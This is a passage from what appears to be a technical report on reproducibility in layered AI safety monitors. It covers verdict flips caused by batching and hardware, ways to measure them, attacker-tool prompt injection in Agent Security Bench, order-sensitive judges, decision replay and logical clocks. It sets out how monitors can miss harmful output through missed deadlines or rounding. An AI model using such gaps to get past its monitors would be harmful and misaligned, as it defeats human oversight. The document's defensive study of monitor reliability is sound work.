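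No such mode guarantees the same score on different hardware. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in GPU type, kernel version, number format and the number of GPUs that share a model. A company that runs one classifier on two generations of GPU can therefore get different scores for the same message, depending on which GPU handles the request. It could send each tier's traffic to one type of machine, or at least record which type produced each score.

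### Reviewing models that write out their reasoning

A reviewing model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before it gives a verdict, and small differences in the arithmetic can change any token that was a close choice. Suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming out differently in another batch, independently of the rest. A classifier that decides with a single token would change its answer in 0.01% of cases. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the chance that at least one token changes is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%.

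Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then in ordinary batches. The two outputs for each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs diverged again almost immediately. Kasa and colleagues saw the same effect with three prompts on GPT-2 in bf16. The first difference appeared after 4 to 14 tokens, and by the end 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens differed. At full precision, none of the three diverged.

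The margin condition therefore has to hold at every token. As long as the leading token's raw score exceeds the next-highest by more than twice the largest possible shift, both runs write the same text. After the first token that breaks the condition, meeting it at later tokens doesn't guarantee the same text, because the two runs no longer have the same input.

Two runs can reason differently and still reach the same verdict, just as "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct. But a reviewing model that considers the phone question might begin "The user has bought" in one run and discuss a forgotten passcode, then begin "The user may have found" in another and discuss theft. None of these experiments measured how often the final decision changes, though batching can flip a model's refusals in the same way.

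LLM-42 makes output repeatable only for selected requests. The server first generates text at full speed in ordinary batches. After each window of 32 to 64 tokens, it runs those tokens through the model again in a pass that always has the same shape. It keeps everything up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the second pass, discards the rest and continues from there. The second pass is fast because the model can check many tokens at once but must generate them one by one.

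In Gond and colleagues' tests of LLM-42, more than half of the requests never needed any tokens regenerated, and the server regenerated at most 11% of tokens. When one request out of eleven needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch from 931 tokens per second to 415, while LLM-42 ran at 911. When every request needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of the eight workloads and 6% slower in the other.

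LLM-42 suits a reviewing model that shares its servers with ordinary chat traffic, because the checking would add work only to the reviews. It releases text only after checking it, so the output arrives in bursts. That would annoy someone reading along, but a monitor's software uses only the final verdict. Zhao and colleagues also describe MarginGate, a variant that runs the second pass only when the margin is small enough for rounding to change the token.

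If the reviewing model picks its tokens at random, those random choices have to repeat too. SGLang's deterministic mode uses the same random seed, 42, for every request unless the caller supplies another.

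## Measuring how often a verdict changes

Batch-invariant software can make a classifier's scores repeatable, but it doesn't fix missed deadlines or late flags. A team needs to measure how often its verdicts change, both to choose remedies and to check how much variation remains after applying them. The published measurements cover single models, single judges and test benchmarks, so their methods apply to a layered system better than their numbers do.

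A measurement takes five steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of recorded inputs, including many that score close to a threshold.
2. Run them several times without changing anything. The share of verdicts that change is the background rate.
3. Change one condition, such as the server load, the type of GPU or the order in which the tiers answer, and run the same inputs again.
4. Count the changed verdicts in each direction and compare them with the background rate.
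5. Read a sample of the changed cases by hand to check that the verdicts really changed.

### Flips that cancel out

The flip rate is the share of inputs whose verdict differs between two runs. Suppose a team runs N inputs twice, and a of them change from allow to block while b change from block to allow. Then

flip rate = (a + b) ÷ N

change in the share blocked = (a − b) ÷ N

The second figure can be close to zero however large the first is. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge which of two models better answered each of 500 prompts, then repeated the test unchanged. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, although on average 21.2% of outcomes differed between two runs. GPT-4.1 was judging quality rather than safety, but refusals can behave the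 same way. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), between 1.0% and 4.3% of refusal labels changed from run to run, and the changes almost cancelled out.

Three possible verdicts allow six kinds of flip, and the team should count each kind separately because some flips skip further review. If the system blocks a message once and allows it the next time, nobody reviews it further, as they would if the system had escalated it.

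With more than two runs, the team can compare every pair. If the system blocks a message in 3 of 10 runs and allows it in the other 7, then 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 pairs differ, so the message has a flip rate of 47%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) averages this rate over all cases and splits the average into two factors, the share of cases whose verdict changes at least once and the average flip rate among those cases. In a pilot test that ran the judge ten times on each of 50 prompts, the factors were 20% and 32.2%, so the average flip rate was 6.4%. The share of cases that change grows with the number of runs, because more runs reveal more unstable cases, so it can only be compared between systems tested with the same number of runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

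### Choosing the cases

Most messages score far from any threshold, so a random sample may contain very few whose verdicts could change. In Yorke's unchanged repeats, 43.4% of outcomes changed when the judge had rated the two answers equal, but only about 5% when it had strongly preferred one. Yorke took these ratings from a separate run. Otherwise, the same random variation would have affected both the choice of cases and the count of changes.

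The set also needs some clear cases. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested judges with reworded versions of the same safety policy. Clear cases accounted for up to 18% to 43% of the changed answers, depending on the model. In one clear case, an agent had correctly refused an obviously illegal request. The judge gave the same answer in every repeat, then reversed it when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy.

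A set with many close cases gives a flip rate that is far too high for ordinary traffic, so the team has to weight the results. Suppose that 1% of the invented system's messages are close to a threshold and 10% of their verdicts flip, while 0.1% of the others flip. The rate for all traffic is

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%

If half of the test set were close cases, the unweighted rate would be about 5%, or 25 times too high.

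### How much judges vary when nothing changes

The team has to measure the background rate under realistic conditions, because it may be zero on an idle server. The team also has to bypass any saved verdicts, or every repeat will return the first result. Ayyagari did not prevent the cloud service from caching, and warns that the true flip rates may therefore be higher than measured.

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the background rate at which safety decisions change when the same input is repeated. The researchers gave several judges 200 requests to moderate and 200 emails to check for phishing, then sent each input two more times. Five general-purpose language models changed their decision on 4.8% to 8.6% of the moderation repeats and 1.5% to 5.2% of the phishing repeats. JEV, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for preset questions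 and writes no text, changed its decision on 1.0% of the moderation repeats and none of the phishing repeats. Llama Guard 3, which was tested only on phishing, also changed none, but it ran on the researchers' own hardware, where other customers' requests could not affect the batch.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, covers nine models and 14 judging tasks, more than half of them about safety or toxicity. It averages the results of three tests, none of which should change the verdict: asking again, adding a random string to the instructions, and swapping the order of two opposing arguments. The researchers chose cases on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so verdicts would probably change less often in ordinary traffic.

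| Source | Task | Most stable judge | Least stable judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Moderation | JEV, 1.0% | GLM-5.1, 8.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Phishing | JEV and Llama Guard 3, 0% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.2% |
| *Jagged Judges* | Safety and other tasks, average of three tests | Claude Opus 4.6, 2% | Grok-4.1 Reasoning, 9% |
| Ayyagari | Which answer is better | Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.13% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 9.7% |

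How often a judge changes its verdict on one task is a poor predictor of how often it does so on another. GLM-5.1 was the least stable judge on moderation but the most stable of the five language models on phishing.

Turning off random sampling reduces verdict changes but does not eliminate them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flip rate of GPT-4o-mini from 13.3% to 2.8%, and that of GPT-4.1-mini from 13.9% to 7.9%.

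Asking for reasoning may make a judge less repeatable. When Yorke's judge wrote out its reasoning before answering, 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed on a repeat, depending on the instructions, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when it gave only the answer. This fits the earlier calculation that a longer text has more chances to diverge. However, the answer-only version also left out other instructions. With the standard criteria, it declared a tie on 43.5% of prompts instead of 18.5%, so the judge became more consistent partly by giving different answers. Consistency is also not evidence of accuracy, as *Instability Floors* (2026) notes about clinical AI agents.

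The team should count changes in the verdict separately from changes in the scores behind it. JEV's severity score changed on 75% of the moderation repeats, but the action changed on only 1%, because most of the score changes did not cross a threshold. The verdict can also change when the scores stay the same. Only the timing differed in the phone question, so a test of the classifiers alone would have found nothing wrong.

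### Subtracting the background

Suppose 10% of verdicts differ between an old type of GPU and a new one. If 9% also differ between two runs on the same GPU, the new hardware explains little of the difference. Yorke corrects for this background rate by measuring it under both conditions and subtracting the average. When the judge's instructions were changed to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed. The background rates were 21.2% with the old instructions and 19.3% with the new ones, so the excess was about 6.7 percentage points.

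A short calculation shows what the excess measures. Suppose the system blocks a certain message with probability p under the old condition and q under the new one, and that runs are independent. Two runs under the old condition differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two under the new condition with probability 2q(1 − q). One run under each differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

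excess = (p − q)²

Squaring the difference in block probability makes small effects hard to see. If a new GPU raises the probability of a block from 30% to 40%, the excess disagreement between verdicts is only one percentage point. The team should therefore also run each message many times under both conditions and compare how often the system blocks it.

Only the condition under test should differ between the runs. A small edit to a monitor's instructions can affect the results far more than background variation does. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared rerunning identical requests with rewording them without changing their meaning. For one model, scores varied about 58 times as much with rewording as with reruns, and for another, about 11 times as much. Alternating between conditions, instead of running one this week and the other next week, keeps gradual changes in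 the service from being mistaken for an effect of the condition.

### When no verdict changes

If a test finds no flips, the true rate may still be above zero. With a true flip rate of p, the chance of seeing no flips in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With no flips in 300 trials, the team can be 95% confident that the flip rate is below about 1%, and with none in 3,000, below about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would still mean a thousand changed verdicts a day on a service that handles a million messages a day.

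Li and colleagues saw no flips for Llama Guard 3 in 400 comparisons and report a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 0%. They calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from their own results, which had no flips, so no sample could contain one. The formula above gives an upper limit of 0.75%, or 1.5% if only the 200 different emails count as independent trials.

The hard part is making the runs independent. Ten repeats of one message on an idle server are closer to one trial than to ten. Three thousand runs in one quiet hour also provide little evidence about missed deadlines at peak load. The team should spread the runs over different messages, machines and times of day.

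When there are flips, an approximate 95% interval for a measured rate f is

f ± 2 × √(f(1 − f) ÷ N)

For example, 20 flips in 1,000 independent trials give a rate of 2%, plus or minus about 0.9 percentage points.

### An alarming result and its correction

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching, which changes the rounding inside a model, also changes its refusals. The tests compared each model's responses to the same prompt in different batches, with random sampling off. Kadadekar paired the safety prompts with ordinary questions about knowledge and reasoning. If batching disturbed answers at random, the labels given to both kinds of response should change about equally often.

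In the first test, on three small models, safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. Batching appeared to disturb safety behaviour almost four times as often as it disturbed ordinary answers. On a smaller set with more fragile prompts, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%.

These labels came from automated scoring. A reviewer then read 63 apparent changes and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most were scoring errors, such as when a model had refused both times in different words. Correcting for these errors reduced the estimated rate to about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected rate for capability questions. Only one person did the review, so the exact figure is uncertain. The review also couldn't find real changes that the scorer had missed, so a team should read some of the cases scored as unchanged too.

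A larger test with 15 models did not confirm the safety effect. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, which is practically the same rate. The flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training did not predict it. The flip rate had a correlation of 0.91 with the share of outputs whose text changed, so a team could use text changes to pick out the models that need closer testing. Kadadekar did not correct these labels by hand, so the rates may be too high.

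The direction of the flips also varied:

- After corrections to the scoring, the first test had 26 changes towards unsafe behaviour and 18 towards safe behaviour. In 44 tosses of a fair coin, a split at least this uneven comes up about 30% of the time.
- Across the 15 models, 159 flips went from complying to refusing and 81 went the other way. A fair coin would produce such a split less than once in a million attempts, though the real evidence is weaker because the tests reused the same prompts.
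- In a test of whether the other requests in a batch matter, 28 of 31 flips went towards unsafe behaviour. The test found no overall effect, but it could not have reliably detected one smaller than 4.7 percentage points.

Finally, Kadadekar took 55 cases whose labels had changed in the first test and ran them again in vLLM on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. With the standard routines, 22 labels changed, but no labels or text changed with batch-invariant routines.

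Only 22 of the 55 cases flipped again with the standard routines. Cases chosen because they flipped once usually flip less often the next time, since some of them flipped by luck. A team that compared a remedy's result with the original 55 flips would credit the remedy with an improvement that would have happened anyway. Kadadekar avoided this by running the same cases with and without the remedy. The upper limit on the flip rate after 0 flips in 55 trials is about 5%, and it applies to these fragile cases, three small models and one type of server.

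### A random setting that changed test results

Ordinary code can make results vary even when the model's arithmetic is repeatable. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) reports an example in Agent Security Bench, which tests whether attackers can manipulate AI agents. In each of its 400 cases, the agent sees a list of tools that includes one from the attacker.

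The benchmark builds this list from a Python set, which has no fixed order. The order depends on the hash seed, a number Python normally picks at random each time a program starts, so the attacker's tool may come first in one run and last in the next.

With the same seed on the same server, all seven agents gave identical results every time. A different seed changed up to 17% of the results for the agent based on Llama-3.1-8B. Its overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 points, because most of the changes cancelled out. To confirm that tool order caused the changes, Bounite and Iklassov looked at 5,439 comparisons in which two seeds happened to produce the same order, and found no changed results. Results changed in 1,313 of the 15,331 comparisons with different orders.

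Sorting the list of tools would make the order repeatable, but it favours the attacker. All the attackers' tools have names that start with a capital letter, such as DiagnosisManipulation, and a standard sort puts capitals before lowercase letters. For the same agent, 193 of the 400 attacks succeeded with the sorted list and 118 with it reversed. A test that always used one of these orders would give the same answer every time and hide the effect of order.

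Bounite and Iklassov use the term "content-free state" for details, such as the hash seed, that carry no information about the system under test. In a layered system, the order in which the tiers answer would be another example. They propose a requirement called decision noninterference: for every case, the probability of each possible result must stay the same when the content-free state changes. If the server is otherwise deterministic, a single changed result shows a violation. If results vary even when the state stays the same, a tester has to compare how often each result occurs under different states.

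### Deciding whether an improvement is real

Their framework, TARE ("Testing Attribution of Reported Effects"), includes a test of whether a difference between two systems could come from content-free state alone. Suppose a team runs 100 harmful messages through an old classifier and a new one, then repeats both runs with a different state. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Old classifier | New classifier | Difference |
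|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages allowed, first state | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful messages allowed, second state | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Messages whose result changed between states | 4 | 3 | |

Each changed result can move the difference by at most one message, so the margin is the total number of changes, 4 + 3 = 7. Both differences are larger than 7, so the new classifier would still allow fewer harmful messages even if another state changed seven results to its disadvantage. Under this test, the improvement can therefore be attributed to the classifier. If 8 and 5 results had changed, the margin would be 13 and the improvement could not be attributed to the classifier.

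The guarantee holds only for states that change no more results than the second state did, and only if nothing else differs between the two systems' runs.

One defence in Agent Security Bench repeats the user's task after every tool result. It lowered the attack success rate on the Llama-3.1-8B agent by 4.5 percentage points with one seed and 1.8 with another. But changing the seed altered 59 of the 400 results without the defence and 44 of the 400 with it. Together these changes give a margin of 25.8 points, which is larger than either reduction, so under this test neither reduction can be attributed to the defence.

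The reduction was still real. Bounite and Iklassov ran the agent with and without the defence under eight new random tool orders, and attacks fell under all eight, by an average of 4.8 points. If the defence had no effect, the chance of all eight differences having the same sign would be only 2 in 256, the same as eight coin tosses all landing the same way. The margin test is useful when somebody may have picked a favourable state, but averaging over states that the tester draws at random is much better for detecting small effects.

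Reading individual cases still matters after a difference passes the test. Another defence reduced successful attacks on an agent based on Mistral-Nemo-12B by about 26 points, well above its margin of 6.2. In 69% of the attacks it stopped, however, the agent had not used any tool. In four other runs, a formatting problem made the server reject every request, and the benchmark reported no successful attacks. Test software for a layered system should therefore record missing answers separately from blocks.

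### Judges that change their answer when the evidence moves

Bounite and Iklassov also tested seven language models as judges of an agent's actions. Each judge received the policy, the conversation and a proposed action, and answered allow, ask or block. The researchers presented each of the 98 proposed actions in 7 to 11 different orders without changing the content.

When the order changed, six of the seven judges changed their answer on 17% to 91% of the actions, and the seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 7%. Repeating the same order changed the answer on at most 4 of 97 actions, so changing the order caused most of the variation. For the three most stable judges, every change was between allow and block.

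These percentages count an action if any of the orders gave a different answer. Between two random orders, 3% to 47% of answers differed. To reduce these contradictions, Bounite and Iklassov suggest asking the judge under three orders and accepting the answer only if all three answers agree. If they don't, the judge abstains, and the system blocks the action or asks a person.

| Judge | Answer changed in at least one order | Contradictions, one order | Contradictions, three orders | Abstentions, three orders |
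|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17% | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 26% | 8% | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65% | 26% | 1% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 47% | 1% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 39% | 1% | 57% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 91% | 39% | 2% | 57% |

The software computes the three orders from the content of the evidence and secret random keys. With the same keys, the same evidence therefore always gets the same three orders, whatever order it arrived in. The contradictions in the table are between two evaluations with different keys. In a live test with Llama-3.1-8B, submitting the evidence in a different order changed the judge's own answer on 41 of the 98 actions, but never changed the combined answer.

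This method needs three model calls per decision. If each call independently misses its deadline 2% of the time, at least one will be late in about 6% of decisions. Accepting a majority verdict reduces abstentions to at most 1% for the three most stable judges, but leaves contradictions on 2% to 5% of actions.

Putting the evidence in one standard order and asking once also makes the answer independent of arrival order, with a third as many calls. But for 2% to 48% of actions, depending on the judge, the answer in the standard order differed from the one that most random orders gave. The actions had no reference answers, so the study measured the judges' consistency, not their accuracy.

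This matters for tiers that run in parallel, although Bounite and Iklassov did not test such a system. Suppose a reviewing model receives reports from the fast screen, the second classifier and a search of the user's history. If the software adds each report to the prompt as it arrives, server load determines their order, and the reviewing model may answer differently even though no report has changed. As with the tiers' scores, the software should collect the reports first and put them in a fixed order. Three reports have only six possible orders, so a team can test all six on its recorded cases.

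## Recording decisions, replaying them and trying other orders of events

To find out why the system allowed a particular message, an investigator needs more than a flip rate, which summarizes many messages. The investigator needs a record complete enough for a program to reproduce the decision. Engineers can also use that program to reorder the recorded events and look for races that have not happened yet.

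### Replaying a decision without rerunning the models

Replay is an old technique for debugging faults that rarely repeat. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that processors are mostly deterministic. An engineer draws a boundary around part of a system and records every input that crosses it, along with anything unpredictable that happens inside. Feeding the recorded values back in from the same starting state makes the computation inside the boundary repeat exactly.

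*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) gives a short proof of why this works. Let s₀ be the starting state, e₁ to eₙ the recorded events in order, and f the code that handles one event:

sₖ = f(sₖ₋₁, eₖ)

Two replays start in the same state. If they are in the same state after k − 1 events, they process the same next event with the same code, so they are in the same state after k. By induction, they finish in the same state. The proof fails if the order of events differs, or if f uses anything outside the record, such as the time of day.

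The designers of a layered safety system can choose where to draw the boundary. In decision replay, the models are outside it, so the second classifier's score of 0.80 is a recorded input, like the user's message. The code inside only compares numbers with thresholds and applies the combination rule. In full replay, the models are inside and have to run again.

Decision replay can therefore be exact even when none of the models is reproducible. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out similar conditions for groups of cooperating agents. The code and configuration must be fixed, and the record must include every model response, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state, but the live models don't have to be deterministic.

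Full replay needs the original model version, the same hardware and usually batch-invariant software. In *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a local model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed. For models hosted by a provider, the paper reports the share of actions that match and doesn't guarantee that all will. An agent's tools can cause mismatches too. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), 80 of 111 recorded runs of coding agents replayed exactly. Most of the other replays failed because a command printed something unpredictable, such as a random token or a list in no fixed order.

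A successful decision replay shows that the code produces that verdict when given those scores in that order. It can't show whether 0.80 was a sensible score for the phone question, or whether the classifier would give it again. It also can't detect some errors in the record. If a bug cut off the end of a message before the classifier read it, the replay will still match, because it uses only the score.

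A replay of a safety decision should match the record event by event, because a matching verdict isn't enough to show that the replay was faithful. The system could have allowed a message because the classifier gave it a low score or because the classifier was late. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that two ways of reconstructing agents' runs differed in 26 cases under a strict comparison. Only four of these differences showed up in the final database checks, and one case could not be measured. The paper doesn't recommend this looser comparison, because the checks left out relevant parts of the stored state.

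Teams can also replay old decisions under new rules. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) records each agent's proposed actions once and runs them through many sets of limits. A safety team could similarly replay last month's decisions with a deadline of 700 milliseconds and count how many verdicts change. This works only if the record includes late replies. Replay can't evaluate a lower threshold for the fast screen, because the second classifier never scored the extra messages that the screen would have passed on.

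### What one record must hold

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact text each tier read | A full replay may test a different text |
| Versions of the models, policy and code | The replay applies today's rules to last month's message |
| Raw scores at full precision, as well as labels | A score of 0.6999999, saved as 0.70, replays as a block |
| Serving context: batch size, padding, number format, hardware and software | An investigator can't tell a rounding difference from a change in the model |
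| Every arrival, deadline and cancellation, in the order the system processed them | The replay can't reproduce a race |
| The stored state that the system read, such as flags and warning counts | A flag added later changes the replayed verdict |
| The combination rule and the list of required tiers | Nobody can tell a missing answer from one the system never needed |

A record of the second sending of the phone question might look like this (all the values are invented):

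```
decision  phone-2        verdict  allow
policy    8              code     c41f
message   hash 9e02...   text stored separately
account   no flags, 0 warnings, version 5512
rule      cascade 3: if second classifier is late,
          start answer, call reviewer, ignore late reply

no.  ms    event
1    0     message arrives
2    10    fast screen v12: 0.4000000, pass on
           (batch 64, bf16, GPU type A)
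3    10    call second classifier, deadline at 510
4    510   deadline passes
5    510   start answer, call reviewer
6    640   second classifier v7: 0.8000000, block, ignored
           (batch 128, bf16, GPU type A)
7    3500  answer complete
8    4510  reviewer v3: block, nothing left to stop
           (batch 16, bf16, GPU type B)
```

Events 4 and 6 show that the classifier evaluated the message, but 130 milliseconds too late. A typical log line with only the verdict and final score would not show this.

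*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) gives a shorter sample record from a system that authorizes agents' actions. It contains a hash of the action, the policy version, a hash of the system's state, the decision, the time and a hash of the previous record. Running the decision again with the same action, policy and state gives the same result without calling the agent's model. But a hash can only confirm that a given state is the right one, so the operator also has to keep the state itself, or a database that can return old versions of it. The sample also omits arrivals and deadlines, which a system with several tiers would need to record.

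With full-length hashes and field names, the record above would be about 2 kilobytes. A service with a million messages a day would need at most about 2 gigabytes a day for these records, or 730 a year, and in practice less, because most messages go no further than the fast screen. Storing the conversation text as well would take another 20 gigabytes a day, or about 7 terabytes a year, if the tiers read an average of 20 kilobytes for each message. Storing each message only once would reduce this, because the text read for each new message includes the earlier ones.

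### Why timestamps can't give the order

The numbers in the first column of the event list matter more than the milliseconds. One program assigned the numbers as it processed the events, so their order is certain. Times from different machines are less reliable because no two clocks agree exactly.

Suppose the second classifier's server has a clock that is 150 milliseconds slow. It sends its score 635 milliseconds after the message arrives, but its log records the time as 485. An investigator who merges the two machines' logs by time will see the score leave before the deadline at 510, and may wrongly blame the network.

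*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defines the order of events without using clocks. Event a happened before event b if both took place in the same process and a came first, if a was the sending of a message and b its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from a to b. If neither happened before the other, the two events are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other.

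A logical clock is a counter that respects this order. Each program starts at 0 and adds 1 for every event. It attaches its counter to each message it sends. A program that receives a message takes the larger of its own counter and the message's, then adds 1. Here are the five messages behind the record above, where the "combiner" is the program that collects the tiers' answers:

| Message | Sender's counter | Receiver's counter, before and after |
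|---|---|---|
| Fast screen sends 0.40 to the combiner | 1 | 0 → 2 |
| Combiner calls the second classifier | 3 | 0 → 4 |
| Combiner calls the reviewing model | 5 | 0 → 6 |
| Second classifier sends 0.80 to the combiner | 5 | 5 → 6 |
| Reviewing model sends its block to the combiner | 7 | 6 → 8 |

The deadline passes between the combiner's two calls, so that event is numbered 4. The late score's arrival is numbered 6. The numbers give the correct order even if the servers' clocks are wrong.

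The classifier sent that score at 5, which is also more than 4, but it could still have sent it before the deadline. No message connects the two events, so they are concurrent, and the score could have spent half a second in the network. Lamport's rule guarantees that a cause has a lower number than its effect, but events with no causal link can be numbered in either order.

Vector clocks remove this ambiguity. Anderson (2007), in *The meaning of “time” in a distributed system*, dates them to work by Mattern in 1989. Each program keeps a counter for every program and sends the whole list with each message. The receiver takes the larger value in each position, then adds 1 to its own. Event a happened before event b only if none of a's counters is higher than b's and at least one is lower. With the counters in the order fast screen, combiner, second classifier and reviewing model, the two events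 are

deadline passes: (1, 3, 0, 0)

classifier sends its score: (1, 2, 2, 0)

The deadline has the higher second counter and the score has the higher third, so the events are concurrent. The drawback is that every message carries a longer list of counters as the number of programs grows.

A system doesn't need either kind of clock if one combiner makes each decision, because the combiner's own numbering determines the verdict. The clocks are useful when an investigator has to merge records from several servers, for example to find out whether information about a flag set by one server could have reached another.

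Neither kind measures how long anything took, so the record still needs ordinary times. You can find out why the score was late by comparing durations, each measured on one machine. If the classifier's server took 190 milliseconds to reply after receiving the request, and the combiner waited 630, the other 440 milliseconds were spent on the network and on waiting outside the classifier. The 150-millisecond error cancels out because it affects both of the server's readings equally.

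### What replay costs in existing tools

The debugger rr, which Mozilla developed for Firefox, records whole programs without changing them. It saves the results of every request to the operating system and the exact points at which the program switches between threads. It runs only one thread at a time, so threads can't change shared memory in an order that rr hasn't recorded. In O'Callahan and colleagues' tests on a laptop, recording made four workloads take 1.49 to 1.79 times as long. A software build that normally used many cores took 7.85 times as long. The compressed recordings grew by 0.08 to 19 megabytes a second, not counting copied files.

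Other designs record with less overhead. *iReplayer* (2018) reports an average slowdown of 3% for programs with several threads. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) proposes recording only the messages between threads and the order in which the threads run. For a safety system, a record of what reaches the combiner is smaller still. An engineer could run the combiner under rr to find a fault inside it, but the slowdown might change whether a reply arrives before its deadline.

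**Workflow systems** use replay to recover from crashes. Temporal requires developers to put all contact with the outside world, including calls to language models, into "activities". The remaining workflow code must be deterministic. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* explains that after a crash, Temporal runs the workflow code again from the beginning. It compares each command with the saved history and returns the stored results of finished activities instead of running them again. This prevents a pizza shop, for example, from billing a customer twice.

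The walkthrough includes a workflow that breaks the rule. The code draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is at least 50. The first run draws 84 and starts a timer. The replay draws 14 and skips the timer, but the history has a timer at that point, so the replay can't continue. Mistral AI warns users of its workflow product that reading the current time causes the same failure.

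A combiner has to read the time to enforce its deadlines. A whole replay may take only 5 milliseconds, so if the combiner checks the clock during the replay, the second classifier's reply will seem to arrive in time and the combiner will block the phone question. The combiner should instead save the end of the deadline as a numbered event, as in the sample record. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a strict replay mode that finds such mistakes. A component that reads the clock passes an ordinary replay but fails a strict one, which identifies the event responsible.

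Workflow systems usually save each step before starting the next, so the delay grows with the number of steps. Li, Chandramouli and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Speculative Execution for Resilient Cloud Applications*, cut the total delay by up to a factor of ten by continuing while the data was being saved and undoing the work after a crash. They expect little benefit for agents, whose computation takes much longer than saving. In the invented system, the reviewing model's four seconds would be much longer than a save, but the fast screen's 10 milliseconds would not. Fatmi measured a median of 0.71 milliseconds to write a decision record on one workstation. The slowest 5% of writes took 3.18 milliseconds or more, about a third of the fast screen's time. The system could save most records in the background and wait for the save only before an irreversible action. A crash would then lose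 the records of the last few ordinary messages.

Long tasks can also exceed the history's size limit. Temporal's *Workflow Execution Limits* gives a maximum of 51,200 events or 50 megabytes for one workflow. At eight events per decision, an agent would reach the event limit after 6,400 checked actions.

**Tools for AI agents** apply the same method to model and tool calls. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the input and output of every call that a developer has marked. Recording added a median of 23 microseconds per call and at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage. Its main operation, cut-point replay, uses recorded results for some calls and runs new code for the rest. In one recording, an agent misread an order for about $1,000 of shares as an order to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. A developer can replay the model's mistake and run only the new version of the trading tool,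 to check that it now rejects the order.

The researchers tested this on six incidents they had built themselves, with simulated models. Cut-point tests failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code in all six. When the researchers introduced 192 small changes into the repaired tools, the tests detected 51, and none of the missed changes let the original unsafe action through. A comparison method that replayed every call, including the tool's, detected none of the changes, because the tool's new code never ran. A safety team that replays everything from the record will likewise learn nothing about a change to its combination rule, so the rule has to run live.

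Chronicle isn't yet suitable for a layered monitor with parallel tiers. It saves a streamed response only in its finished form and doesn't capture tool calls that run at the same time. It checks that each call happens as often as before, but not that different calls happen in the same order. Chawla and Koul say a running hash over the sequence would let it check the order too.

A buyer should ask what a product means by "replay". *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, has five replay modes, and three of them don't run anything. Its "exact" mode only reports whether a run's software environment and random seeds were recorded well enough for the run to qualify for exact replay.

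### Testing orders that haven't happened yet

A recorded decision shows only one order of events. Suppose two requests from the same user each go through five steps that read or change shared records. To interleave them, choose which five of the ten places the first request's steps take:

10! ÷ (5! × 5!) = 252

A third request raises the number of possible orders to 756,756. Ordinary tests try only a few of them, usually the same ones, because a quiet test server always behaves much the same way.

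The tests need a rule that must hold in every order of events. A good rule for the invented system is "once any tier has blocked, no more of the answer goes out". The sample record breaks it, because the second classifier blocks at event 6 and the answer continues until event 7. A program could search all the stored records for such violations. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe PObserve, an Amazon tool that compares logs from live systems with a formal description of the permitted behaviour. But searching logs finds a fault only after it has affected somebody.

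**Model checking** finds faults in a design before anyone writes the code. Engineers describe the system's possible states and steps in a formal language such as TLA+. A program called a model checker then explores every order of steps that the description allows and prints a sequence that breaks the rule, if there is one. For the phone question, the description would need little more than a timer, a classifier whose reply can come at any moment, and an answer in several pieces. The checker would print a sequence in which the deadline passes, the block arrives, and then another piece of the answer goes out.

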